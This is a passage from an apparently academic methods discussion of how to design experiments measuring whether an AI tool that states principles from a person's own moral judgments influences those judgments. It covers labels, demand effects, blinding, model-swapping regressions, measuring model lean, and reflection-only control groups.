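### When the label credits the participant

None of these experiments told people that a text came from their own answers, as Ana's tool does. That label could affect people quite differently from an AI label. Ana can distrust an outside adviser, but rejecting a rule presented as her own feels like contradicting herself. The students who accepted Forer's astrology sketch and the people in the park who defended reversed opinions suggest how strong this effect can be.

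A label can also change what people assume about how a text was written. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people very short stories. The labels had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed the stories or how original they found them, but people thought the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. Ana may similarly assume that the model studied her 20 answers carefully and considered many rules before choosing this one.

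So the label is a treatment and needs its own control. The simplest is to show some people their own induced principle with the label and others their own without it, which requires no lie. Researchers can do the same with strangers' principles to learn whether the label works even when it is wrong, but then they have to lie about where the principle came from. Suppose people change 4 judgments on average when shown their own principle with the label and 3 without it, and 2.5 when shown a stranger's principle with the label and 1 without it. The label then adds 1 judgment for a person's own principle and 1.5 for a stranger's. Researchers who compared only people's own labelled principles with strangers' unlabelled ones would find a difference of 3, and might attribute all of it to how well the principles matched people's judgments.

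Some of the label's effect can be legitimate. If a rule really does come from Ana's answers, knowing that is relevant and could reasonably make her look harder at the cases that break it. But this doesn't justify the extra 1.5 judgments for a stranger's principle, which didn't come from her answers.

The label's exact wording also matters. "A model wrote this after reading your answers" is a weaker claim than "This is the rule behind your answers", and a third label could go further and present the rule as Ana's own words. She would believe this only if she had written something earlier, so researchers would need to ask everyone to explain a few verdicts in writing during the first session. Comparing the three labels would show how much of the effect depends on the stronger claims.

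### When participants try to help the researcher

Ana may also change her judgments because she thinks the researchers want her to, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. The risk seems particularly high here because the tool shows her a rule and then sends her back to her answers, which suggests fairly strongly that she is expected to change them.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much such hints matter by giving them on purpose. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants, and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, for instance, some people learned that the researchers expected them to prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated:

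effect of revealing the aim = (treatment − control, aim revealed) − (treatment − control, aim not revealed)

If participants were trying to help, revealing the aim should have made the original effects larger, but it didn't. In some versions, participants were also offered 25 cents for confirming the hypothesis. This sometimes moved the results in the requested direction, but there was no detectable change on average across all the experiments.

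De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, used deliberate hints to put limits on the problem. They gave hints in both directions, on the assumption that people's undisturbed behaviour lies somewhere between the two results. For Ana's trial, the researchers would tell some participants that they expect answers to become more consistent the second time, and tell others that they expect answers to become less consistent. Suppose fit rises by this many judgments:

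| | Hint: less consistent | No hint | Hint: more consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a principle | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Rereads the cases | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Without hints, seeing a principle changes 2.5 judgments, as in the earlier example. The lowest plausible effect is 3.7 − 1.7, or 2.0, which assumes that demand raised the result in the group that saw the principle and lowered it in the control group. The opposite assumption gives the highest, 4.4 − 1.2, or 3.2. Because this whole range is above zero, demand alone can't explain the effect. By Mummolo and Peterson's formula, revealing the aim adds (4.4 − 1.7) − (4 − 1.5), or 0.2 judgments, to the effect.

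These bounds hold only if the explicit hints are at least as strong as any participants picked up by themselves, and if people go along with them. Some may do the opposite out of irritation. De Quidt and colleagues (2018) found fairly narrow bounds, averaging 0.13 standard deviations over 11 standard tasks.

Later work mostly supports this. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could produce false results by pushing the two sides of a comparison in different directions. They tried this in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and it never eliminated or reversed an effect. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

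Even so, a trial like Ana's should measure demand instead of assuming that it is small. In a typical survey experiment, each person sees only one version of a text, so they would have to work out what the other versions said before they could give the response the researchers expect. Many don't pay enough attention even to remember a hypothesis they have just read. Someone who spends an hour on moral dilemmas is probably more attentive, and they can easily tell from the rule which response the researchers expect.

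Plain wording can reduce the pressure. Before the second round, everyone could read that they may change all, some or none of their answers, and that researchers are interested both in people who change nothing and in people who change a lot. The software should give every group the same instructions, so that no assistant can encourage one group more than another. Anyone who scores how well a vague principle fits should not know which group the participant was in.

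However, users of a commercial version of the tool would also get the impression that they should be consistent. If Ana changes four judgments for that reason, and would do the same at home, her changes are part of the tool's real influence and not an artefact of the study. With the hints, researchers can measure only the effect of what she thinks they expect. To measure the rest, they could randomly vary whether the tool invites people to revise their judgments or just shows them the principle.

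### Checking whether the blinding worked

Participants who see no label may still have a belief about who wrote a principle. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An unlabelled group therefore includes people with different beliefs about the source, and the proportions will shift as AI-written text becomes more familiar.

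All those messages came from GPT-4o, so the guesses can't show whether people can tell AI writing from human writing. Testing that requires texts by both. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing the source, then guess it. People preferred GPT-4's evaluations and identified the source more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's seemed better. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

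If style reveals who wrote a text, researchers have to match the styles. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Festor and colleagues picked the human and GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had found most human, but the two groups of texts still differed greatly in how human they seemed. The author of Ana's principle should be easier to hide, because the principle is a single sentence and every author can use the same fixed form.

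The check itself is a question at the end of the session: did a person or an AI write this principle, or don't you know? The percentage of correct guesses can mislead. If a model wrote 80 of 100 principles and everyone guesses "AI", 80% are right although nobody can tell the difference. A better measure is:

failure of blinding = share guessing "AI" when the model wrote it − share guessing "AI" when a person wrote it

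If the shares are 50% and 45%, the difference is 5 percentage points, and blinding mostly worked. In the example where everyone guesses "AI", the difference is zero.

Researchers can check in the same way whether participants worked out the study's aim. Mummolo and Peterson offered a list of six or seven hypotheses, and 33% of participants given no hint picked the right one, compared with the 14% to 17% expected from random guessing. Both questions should come after all the moral judgments, because asking earlier would make people think about the answer while they judge.

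Excluding participants who saw through the blinding or forgot their label can undo the benefit of the random draw. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of the 931 people in their first experiment for misremembering their instructions, which left 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with none. If the groups started out equal, the exclusions removed about half of the unlabelled group but only about a seventh of the AI group, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Gallegos and colleagues reported their results with and without exclusions. Excluding people who doubted their label increased the gap between the human and AI labels from 1.04 to 1.82 points, but it also removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group the draw assigned, whatever they guessed.

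### Influence without a name attached

If the blinding works, Ana doesn't know that an AI wrote the rule, so that can't affect whether she follows or rejects it. But the model still chose which rule to show her from those that fit her judgments, and researchers can study that choice only by changing the model while keeping her judgments the same.

The other experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that a recommendation can keep most of its influence even when people don't respect its author. In one, 490 people first asked an AI adviser for help with their own problems. It gave half of them useless advice, such as holding daily interpretive dance sessions to fix a group project. People rated this version far lower, but its later moral advice changed their judgments about as much as the same advice from the competent version.

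In another experiment, 663 people read a recommendation for the selfish option. It came with sensible reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma instead of reasons, or absurd reasons involving fortune-telling squirrels. The summary worked about as well as the sensible reasons, and the absurd reasons pushed people away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with a recommendation unless something about it looks wrong. Everyone in these two experiments knew that the adviser was an AI, so the results don't show how people respond to an anonymous recommendation. But if people follow a recommendation without reasons from an adviser they rate poorly, they may well follow an anonymous one too.

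Blinding also keeps participants from allowing for a model's bias. Ana could do so if she knew which model had written her principle and that this model tends to favour years of life. A blinded trial may therefore find more influence through content than the same model would have in a tool that openly disclosed its lean.

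## Changing the model while keeping the person's judgments fixed

Suppose researchers send Ana's 20 judgments to two language models. When the models judge such cases themselves, model A usually favours the younger patient and model B the older one. Each model writes a principle for Ana, and the researchers randomly choose which one she reads. They do the same for every participant. If the final views of model A's readers and model B's readers differ by more than chance would explain, the choice of model caused the difference.

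### The regression

A person's *position* is the share of cases in which they favour the younger patient, and a model's lean is the same share for the model. Researchers can measure the final position on fresh cases and then fit this equation:

final position = a + b × initial position + c × lean of the assigned model + error

The coefficient c is the number of points by which people finish higher for each extra point of lean in the model that wrote their principle. Suppose model A favours the younger patient in 80% of cases and model B in 20%. After an adjustment for where everyone started, A's readers finish at 56% and B's at 50%:

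c = (56 − 50) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.10

Over 20 cases, the models' totals differ by 12 verdicts and their users' totals differ by 1.2, so a tenth of the difference between the models carried over to their users.

A result like this could arise if everyone moved a fixed fraction w of the way from their own position to the model's lean:

final = initial + w × (lean − initial) = (1 − w) × initial + w × lean

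Then c equals w. If w is 0.10, someone who starts at 30% finishes at 35% after reading A's principle and at 29% after reading B's. Psychologists who study advice use a similar fraction, and *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites research that puts it at roughly 0.20 to 0.30. People in advice experiments usually see the adviser's actual answer, while Ana sees only a one-sentence rule, so 0.10 would be quite a large value for w.

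People seem to change their judgments mainly when a model disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed 32.7% of their answers when a biased AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people who talked with a chatbot that always opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that took their side. That study had only 83 participants, and the difference between the opposing and supportive chatbots was not statistically significant.

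The random draw already makes the comparison fair, so the equation includes the initial position to make the estimate more precise. Suppose final positions have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.8 with initial positions. With 100 people per model, including the initial position reduces the margin of error for the gap between the groups from about 4.2 points to 2.5. An estimate of 0.10 for c would then have a margin of error of 0.04 instead of 0.07.

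The distance between the two models' leans matters even more. If one model favoured the younger patient in 55% of cases and the other in 45%, the same margin of 2.5 points would give c a margin of ±0.25, which is too wide to be useful. Reaching the original precision would take 36 times as many participants.

An average c of 0.10 includes people whom the swap could not have affected. Both models write a principle for everyone, so researchers know before the draw who would get the same principle from either. Suppose 70% of participants would. Their final positions shouldn't depend on the draw, so the whole 6-point gap comes from the other 30%, among whom the gap must be 20 points. For them, c is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. The 70% also provide a check, because if their final positions do differ by assigned model, the cause is either chance or a fault in the trial, such as a screen that reveals the model's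 name.

### Measuring which way a model leans

If the models' leans really differed by 30 points instead of 60, c would be 0.20, so an error in measuring the models leads to an error in what we conclude about the people. Asking a model for its verdicts can produce large errors. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

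In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with other people's interests, and more inclined to do nothing when acting would break a moral rule. A second study with 490 people found the same preference for inaction. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question affected the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. Such a model would seem to favour the older patient if researchers asked "Should the younger patient go first?" and the younger one if they asked the reverse.

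The remedy is to ask each question in opposite forms and average the answers. For Ana's cases, researchers can swap the order in which the two patients appear:

lean = (share choosing the younger patient when listed first + share choosing the younger patient when listed second) ÷ 2

If a model picks the younger patient 90% of the time when that patient comes first and 50% when that patient comes second, its lean is the average, 70%. The 40-point difference comes from the order.

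*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) applied this idea on a much larger scale, with 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models. Reversing the question shifted the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, by 0.91 out of a possible 1. Nearly all of this shift came from a bias toward the word "no" and toward whichever option came last. Some newer models passed this test but tended to approve of whatever the question proposed, a bias that appeared only when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Ana's cases partly avoid the problem because the model picks one of two patients and doesn't approve or oppose anything.

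Huang's simplest solution was to let the models answer in their own words and have a second model record their decisions. Of the responses, 97.5% contained a definite decision, and two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored. The results had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate set of graded ratings.

Graded ratings have a drawback for the regression. Huang warns that a given rating may not mean the same thing for two models. Counting verdicts avoids this problem, because a lean of 80% means 16 of 20 cases for any model or person judging the same cases. Values questionnaires are a poor substitute for counting verdicts. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the values that models reported on a questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the values they acted on in specific scenarios.

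Companies also update their models, and Huang found that the amount of reasoning a model does can change its biases. Researchers should record the model's exact version and settings, and measure its lean again when the trial ends.

### Evidence that a model's lean reaches its users

Two papers from 2023 showed early on that this could happen. Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant biased for or against it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's view, and significantly more likely to say they held that view.

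The other paper, by Krügel and colleagues, appears in the references of *OMIT the Action* (2026), and its title states its finding, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Inconsistent advice complicates the regression, because advice with a lean of 50% can still push users in opposite directions.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments with writing assistants by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in education while a model suggested phrases in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the model's suggestions supported than those of people who wrote alone. A third group read the same arguments as a list and shifted less.

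About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and they shifted too. If principles work the same way, Ana could reject the rule she reads and still be influenced by it. This is another reason to keep people who reject their principle in the analysis.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's attitudes on four topics, including the death penalty and fracking, weeks before showing them the model's suggestions. People's views again moved toward the model's side, while the control group's didn't. Warning people about the bias made no difference. The suggestions favoured only one side of each topic, so the researchers couldn't calculate c, which also requires a version with the opposite bias.

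In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of influence works by analysing logs of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewing 19 people while replaying their sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished forming their own ideas, then built on it. Seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could edit everything. Ana is in a similar position if she reads the model's rule before trying to state one herself.

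Much larger experiments have measured how well models persuade when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions.

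Ana's model is only supposed to describe her judgments, so these results are closer to an upper limit than a prediction. Lyu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the swapping design, in which people discussed dilemmas with a deontological or a utilitarian version of GPT-4o. But neither version wrote principles from people's own judgments, and we can't calculate c from the published scores because they don't put the models' leans on the same scale as the participants' positions.

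### When both models lean the same way

Suppose the two models favour the younger patient in 70% and 68% of cases. Everyone starts at 50% and moves a tenth of the way toward the model's lean (c = 0.1), so the groups finish at 52% and 51.8%. Each group has moved about 2 points in the same direction, but the gap between them is only 0.2 points. If the margin of error on that gap is 2.5 points, the researcher can only estimate that c is between about −1.2 and 1.4. A researcher who looked only at the gap might correctly report that the choice of model didn't matter, but couldn't tell whether the models influenced people.

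Widely used models do seem to be this similar. *Knowing But Not Doing* describes ten frontier models as strikingly uniform in their values, while the 47 people in the same study varied a good deal. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of frontier models gave the same moral verdict about 91% of the time. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models put more weight on care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and sanctity, than a representative sample of Americans did. However, Xu, Zhu and Yan found that nine models differed in their preferences when given dilemmas about people with different protected characteristics, with open-source models favouring marginalised groups more strongly.

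*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) in effect swapped one ordinary model for another by randomly assigning 4,088 Americans to one of six, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals with the model, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations changed people's views compared with the travel conversations, but the researchers found no significant difference between the models on 11 of the 12 topics. The difference on the other topic, US emissions targets, was no longer significant once they corrected for having run 12 tests.

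On average, the changes went in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls, where a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial. They may be right, but without the travel group, the similarity between the models could have been mistaken for a lack of influence.

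Another experiment is closer to Ana's loop because the models restated what people had already said. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK for their political opinions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then turned each person's rating, notes or own paragraph into a new paragraph, which the person could edit. Readers who didn't know about the AI judged the writers to be more extreme and more confident from these paragraphs than from the writers' own. On 20 scales covering such impressions, the three models shifted readers' ratings by an average of 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points out of 100, and no two models shifted the same scale in significantly opposite directions. The writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and 63% of the time they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

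If models restate moral views in the same way, both of Ana's principles might be firmer than her judgments justify, and swapping the models wouldn't reveal it. The models might also draw on the same few ideas. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the ten values models mentioned most made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

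### Steering the models on purpose

Researchers who can't find two models with different leans can make them. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) showed that a prompt can make a model emphasise a chosen moral concern. The two models that Lyu and colleagues used differed in their instructions and not in their size or training. Their second study, with 274 people, also had a group that judged the dilemmas without a model:

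| Average score | Deontological model | No model | Utilitarian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Utilitarian inclination | −0.59 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

The groups with the deontological and utilitarian models differed by 0.73 in deontological inclination and 1.21 in utilitarian inclination. Comparing each group with the one that had no model shows that the deontological model accounts for 0.63 of the first gap, while the utilitarian model's small share could easily be due to chance. Each model accounts for about half of the second gap, moving people about 0.6 in its own direction.

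Steered models can also help estimate an influence that ordinary models share. Suppose experiments with steered models give a c of 0.10. If an ordinary model has a lean of 70% and people start at 50%, that model should move people by about 0.10 × (70 − 50), or 2 percentage points. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the distance between the model's lean and people's starting point, and that people respond to a steered model's principles as they would to an ordinary model's. The estimate also covers only the dimension that the researchers chose. If every model tends toward short rules about a single feature, steering two of them on age won't show how that tendency affects people.

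The assumption about people's responses could fail, because steering may change how good a principle is as well as which way it leans. Röttger and colleagues had this problem when they tried to stop models from making writers sound more extreme. Telling the models to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help. The researchers also had the model write several paragraphs and used a program to predict which one readers would find closest to the writer's stance. Choosing that paragraph cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4. But it also reduced the AI's boost to how clear and confident the writers seemed by about 27%, and the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

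A prompt can also have side effects. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, a model told to prioritise avoiding harm gave 39% less in a donation task than one told to prioritise loyalty.

For Ana's trial, I would vary which principle the tool shows and keep the model's instructions the same. The model writes 30 candidate principles from her judgments, and a program discards any that match fewer than 13 of those judgments. One version of the tool then shows her the remaining principle that picks the younger patient most often, and the other shows her the one that picks the younger patient least often. Each version's lean is how often its principles pick the younger patient. Both principles fit her judgments about equally well, so a difference in fit can't explain much of the result. They might still differ in clarity, which outside raters can check before the trial.

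Steering a single model both ways would also keep the versions equally persuasive in other respects, whereas two separate models might differ. Hackenburg and colleagues gave two releases of GPT-4o the same persuasive task, and the March 2025 release moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 release. Suppose model A moves people 15% of the way toward its lean of 80%, and model B moves them 5% of the way toward its lean of 20%. If everyone starts at 50%, A's readers finish at 54.5% and B's at 48.5%. The gap is 6 points and c is 0.10, which doesn't show that A is three times as influential as B. Researchers who want to use two models can steer each one both ways and calculate c separately for each.

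### When several outcomes would be acceptable

A coefficient above zero may show only that the models affected which of several coherent views people reached, not that anyone finished with a view they shouldn't hold. Confidence ratings can help test this. Suppose c is 0.25 in cases people felt unsure about and 0.02 in cases they felt sure about. Then the models mostly affected how people answered questions they had left open. If c is 0.10 in both kinds of case, people also gave up firm judgments in favour of the model's, and the compatibility of their views with either rule explains less of the result.

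Even the first pattern matters when many people use the same tool. If a coin toss decided which of two equally good rules each person adopted, about half would end up with each, but a model that favors one rule would lead most of them to that rule. Each person's final view might be reasonable, but the company that supplies the model would have decided which view became more common.

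## Comparison with reflection without a model

Swapping models can show that Ana's final view depends on which model wrote her principle, but not whether she needed a model at all. If ten quiet minutes with her 20 cases would have made her just as consistent, the tool adds nothing, however accurately it describes her. A control group that only rereads its cases is a rather weak comparison, because a person working alone can do more. Ana could try to write the rule herself, or look for conflicts among her verdicts.

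### A ladder of comparison groups

Researchers can start from plain rereading and add one ingredient at a time. Suppose everyone judges the 20 cases, spends ten minutes on whatever their group does, and judges the cases again. Ten pairs of fresh cases then test their matched-pair consistency. The results here are invented:

| What the group does for ten minutes | Pairs judged alike | Compared with | Difference | What the difference measures |
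|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated task | 7.0 | | | |
| Thinks about the cases | 7.2 | Unrelated task | 0.2 | Time to think |
| Writes its own principle | 7.9 | Thinking | 0.7 | Putting a view into a rule |
| Sees its own inconsistent pairs | 8.3 | Thinking | 1.1 | Learning where verdicts clash |
| Reads a principle written by a person | 8.7 | Writing its own | 0.8 | Getting the rule from someone else |
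| Reads a principle written by the model | 9.0 | A person's principle | 0.3 | Having a model write the rule |

In a trial with only the top and bottom groups, the whole change of 2.0 pairs would appear to come from the AI. The other groups show that 0.9 of it comes from thinking and from trying to state a rule, and only 0.3 depends on having a model write the rule. People who saw their inconsistent pairs showed most of the change without reading any principle.

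Detecting a difference of 0.3 between groups takes about 44 times as many participants as detecting one of 2.0, so few trials could recruit enough people to include every group. A trial meant to inform whether to offer the tool at all could compare it with thinking alone. Testing whether AI in particular has an effect requires the group that reads a principle written by a person but labelled the same way as the model's.

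The groups that don't use a model also help measure pull toward the model. If people who only think about the cases drift toward saving the most years of life, a model that favors this principle will seem to have pulled them, although they never saw the model's principle. Subtracting the thinking group's drift removes this error. Subtracting the change in the group given an unrelated task removes only the chance changes that occur when people answer twice.

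### Equal time and equal effort

The software can keep everyone on the same screen for ten minutes, but that doesn't make them do the same amount of work. Writing a rule that covers 20 cases is hard, while reading one takes a few seconds. Readers then have more than nine minutes to check the rule against their answers, and the checking may be what helps them. One remedy is to have every group spend six minutes on its own material and four looking through the cases, except the group with the unrelated task, which would continue that task for all ten. Everyone can also write a few sentences about what they have just done, so that no group only reads.

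Researchers should still ask people how hard they worked. If the groups differ, reporting the difference is better than adjusting for it, since extra effort may be part of how an ingredient works. For example, a rule that makes Ana curious about her answers helps her partly by making her try harder.

Giving both groups equal time can also hide the tool's main advantage, which may be speed. With a principle from the model, Ana might get as far in two minutes as she would in half an hour alone. A ten-minute comparison would then favour the model, while a longer one might show no difference, and both results would be correct. Testing the thinking group with both a short and a long time limit would reveal this.

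### What thought alone does to attitudes

The thinking group's views may change for reasons that have little to do with correcting mistakes. In an experiment by Sadler and Tesser (1973), people had either a likeable or a dislikeable partner. Some then had time to think about the partner, while a distracting task kept the others from doing so. Compared with the distracted people, those who thought about a likeable partner ended up with a more favourable view, and those who thought about a dislikeable partner ended up with a less favourable one. They had learned nothing new in the meantime. They also listed more thoughts that agreed with their first impression than the distracted people did, and about as many that went against it.

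Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) describe Abraham Tesser's later explanation, that thinking makes an attitude more internally consistent. This is a problem for experiments that use consistency as an outcome, because the process that makes people more extreme also makes them more consistent. Ana could become more consistent in ten minutes just by talking herself further into her first reaction. Downing and colleagues also suspected that stating an attitude repeatedly makes it more extreme, in which case even answering the same questions again would affect people's attitudes.

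The mere thought effect depends on how long people think. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, link the effect to people's confidence in their thoughts and say that it can reverse when people have too much time. The effect may also depend on the kind of thinking. According to a dissertation, *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005), earlier research suggests that mere thought should make attitudes more extreme and that analysing one's reasons should make them less so. The group that thinks and the group that writes a principle could therefore move in opposite directions before any model is involved.

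Ana's verdicts don't come in degrees, so if her attitude became more extreme, she would be more confident in her verdicts or start deciding close cases the same way. Researchers can look for both changes in the thinking group.

### Reflection that made choices worse

Analysing reasons can lead people to judgements that match expert opinion less well. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with experts than students who just rated them. In another study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's.

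Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each result. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike, so people distinguish less between them.

The explanation about poor criteria applies whether Ana or a model writes the rule. She may drop her sense that one patient has been let down too often simply because it is harder to put into words than "years of life." If people who write their own principles lose the same kinds of judgment as people who read the model's, the cause is probably the format of a short rule rather than the model's lean.

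People's ratings of jam can be compared with experts' ratings, but there are no agreed correct answers about which patient to treat, so the same test can't show that reflection makes moral judgments worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also accept that a change of attitude after analysing reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. But they think the change can have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked to analyse their reasons.

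### Order effects in philosophers who reflected

People with training might reflect better than the students who tasted jam. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in 2015 with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. In the "switch" version, a person diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one. In the "push" version, the person shoves a hiker in front of it, and in the "drop" version, a lever drops someone into its path.

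Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

But the order of the cases still mattered. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they had already judged one of the other versions. When "switch" came first, 24% gave it the same rating as "push", compared with 45% when it came second. Neither reflection nor philosophical training detectably reduced these effects, although the study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small reduction. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike was 26% in one order and 56% in the other.

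The wording of the options also affected the philosophers' choices. In a disaster scenario, 79% chose a gamble over a certain outcome when the wording gave the number of people who would die, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved.

Reflection changed people's answers. Those who had to reflect rated the two trolley cases alike 39% of the time, compared with 54% for everyone else. Their answers depended on the order of the cases as much as the quick answers did, so the difference alone doesn't show that reflection helped people notice something.

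The results on general principles were mixed. The doctrine of double effect says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The order of the cases influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine in the 2012 study, but it made no clear difference in 2015 (59% versus 62%). But among the non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine if they had judged the "push" case and 50% if they had judged the "drop" case, though the doctrine treats both cases alike. So a principle that Ana writes by herself can also depend on which cases were in her set.

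*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that others have since confirmed the effects of order on philosophers. A minute and a half is very little time to reflect, though, and people who spent a week on the cases might do better.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

People change their answers a lot when someone points out where they clash. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. The same choice came up in several forms. For instance, one screen might show a gamble in two stages and another only the final odds. Anyone who follows standard decision theory would choose the same way both times, but about a quarter of the students didn't.

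The students then saw pairs of their own choices side by side. They said whether it made sense to choose the same in both or to choose differently, and could change one choice, both or neither. About half of the pairs were placebos, in which the student had already chosen consistently. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised their choices in 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the placebos. Between their initial choices and the end of the second session, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

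Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the inconsistencies were mistakes, but they admit that a procedure like theirs inevitably hints at what the researchers want. The placebos show that students didn't simply change their answers whenever they had the chance. But the answers in the placebo pairs already agreed, so students had no reason to change them. The 1.9% therefore can't show whether students revised the other pairs because they saw a mistake or because the screen made disagreement look like a mistake.

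Two other results make mere compliance a less convincing explanation. The students stayed inconsistent through every round on one rule, about whether the events leading up to a choice should matter, so they weren't simply making all their choices match. And although individual choices changed a great deal, the researchers found no systematic change in how much risk students were willing to take, though their estimates were noisy. Help that lets people repair their views by their own standards could well produce this pattern of many revisions with no common direction. However, every student went through the procedure, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

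Ana's trial could borrow the method without a language model. She has already ticked the features that shouldn't matter, so a simple program can find pairs among her 20 cases that differ only in those features but that she judged differently. The researchers would have to include some suitable pairs in the set. Ana would then see a question about whether it makes sense to treat the two cases differently, with the same four options.

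A better placebo would be a pair of cases that a participant judged differently for a reason she had endorsed, such as a large gap in the chance of recovery. If she also changes those judgments to match each other, she is doing what the screen suggests. Giving people a rule that has no good reason behind it and counting how often they revise toward it applies the same idea.

The test still favors the group that has just studied pairs of cases, because that practice will lead them to look for pairs among the new cases. Spacing the new pairs further apart would help, as would adding a measure that doesn't use pairs, such as whether people correct ages they misread.

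### Whether unaided reflection is a neutral standard

The group without a model may not show what people really think. Its members may have become more extreme just by thinking, dropped whatever they couldn't put into words, and been influenced by the order in which the cases came up. A difference between Ana's group and the unaided group is therefore not necessarily the model's doing, and a smaller difference is not necessarily better.

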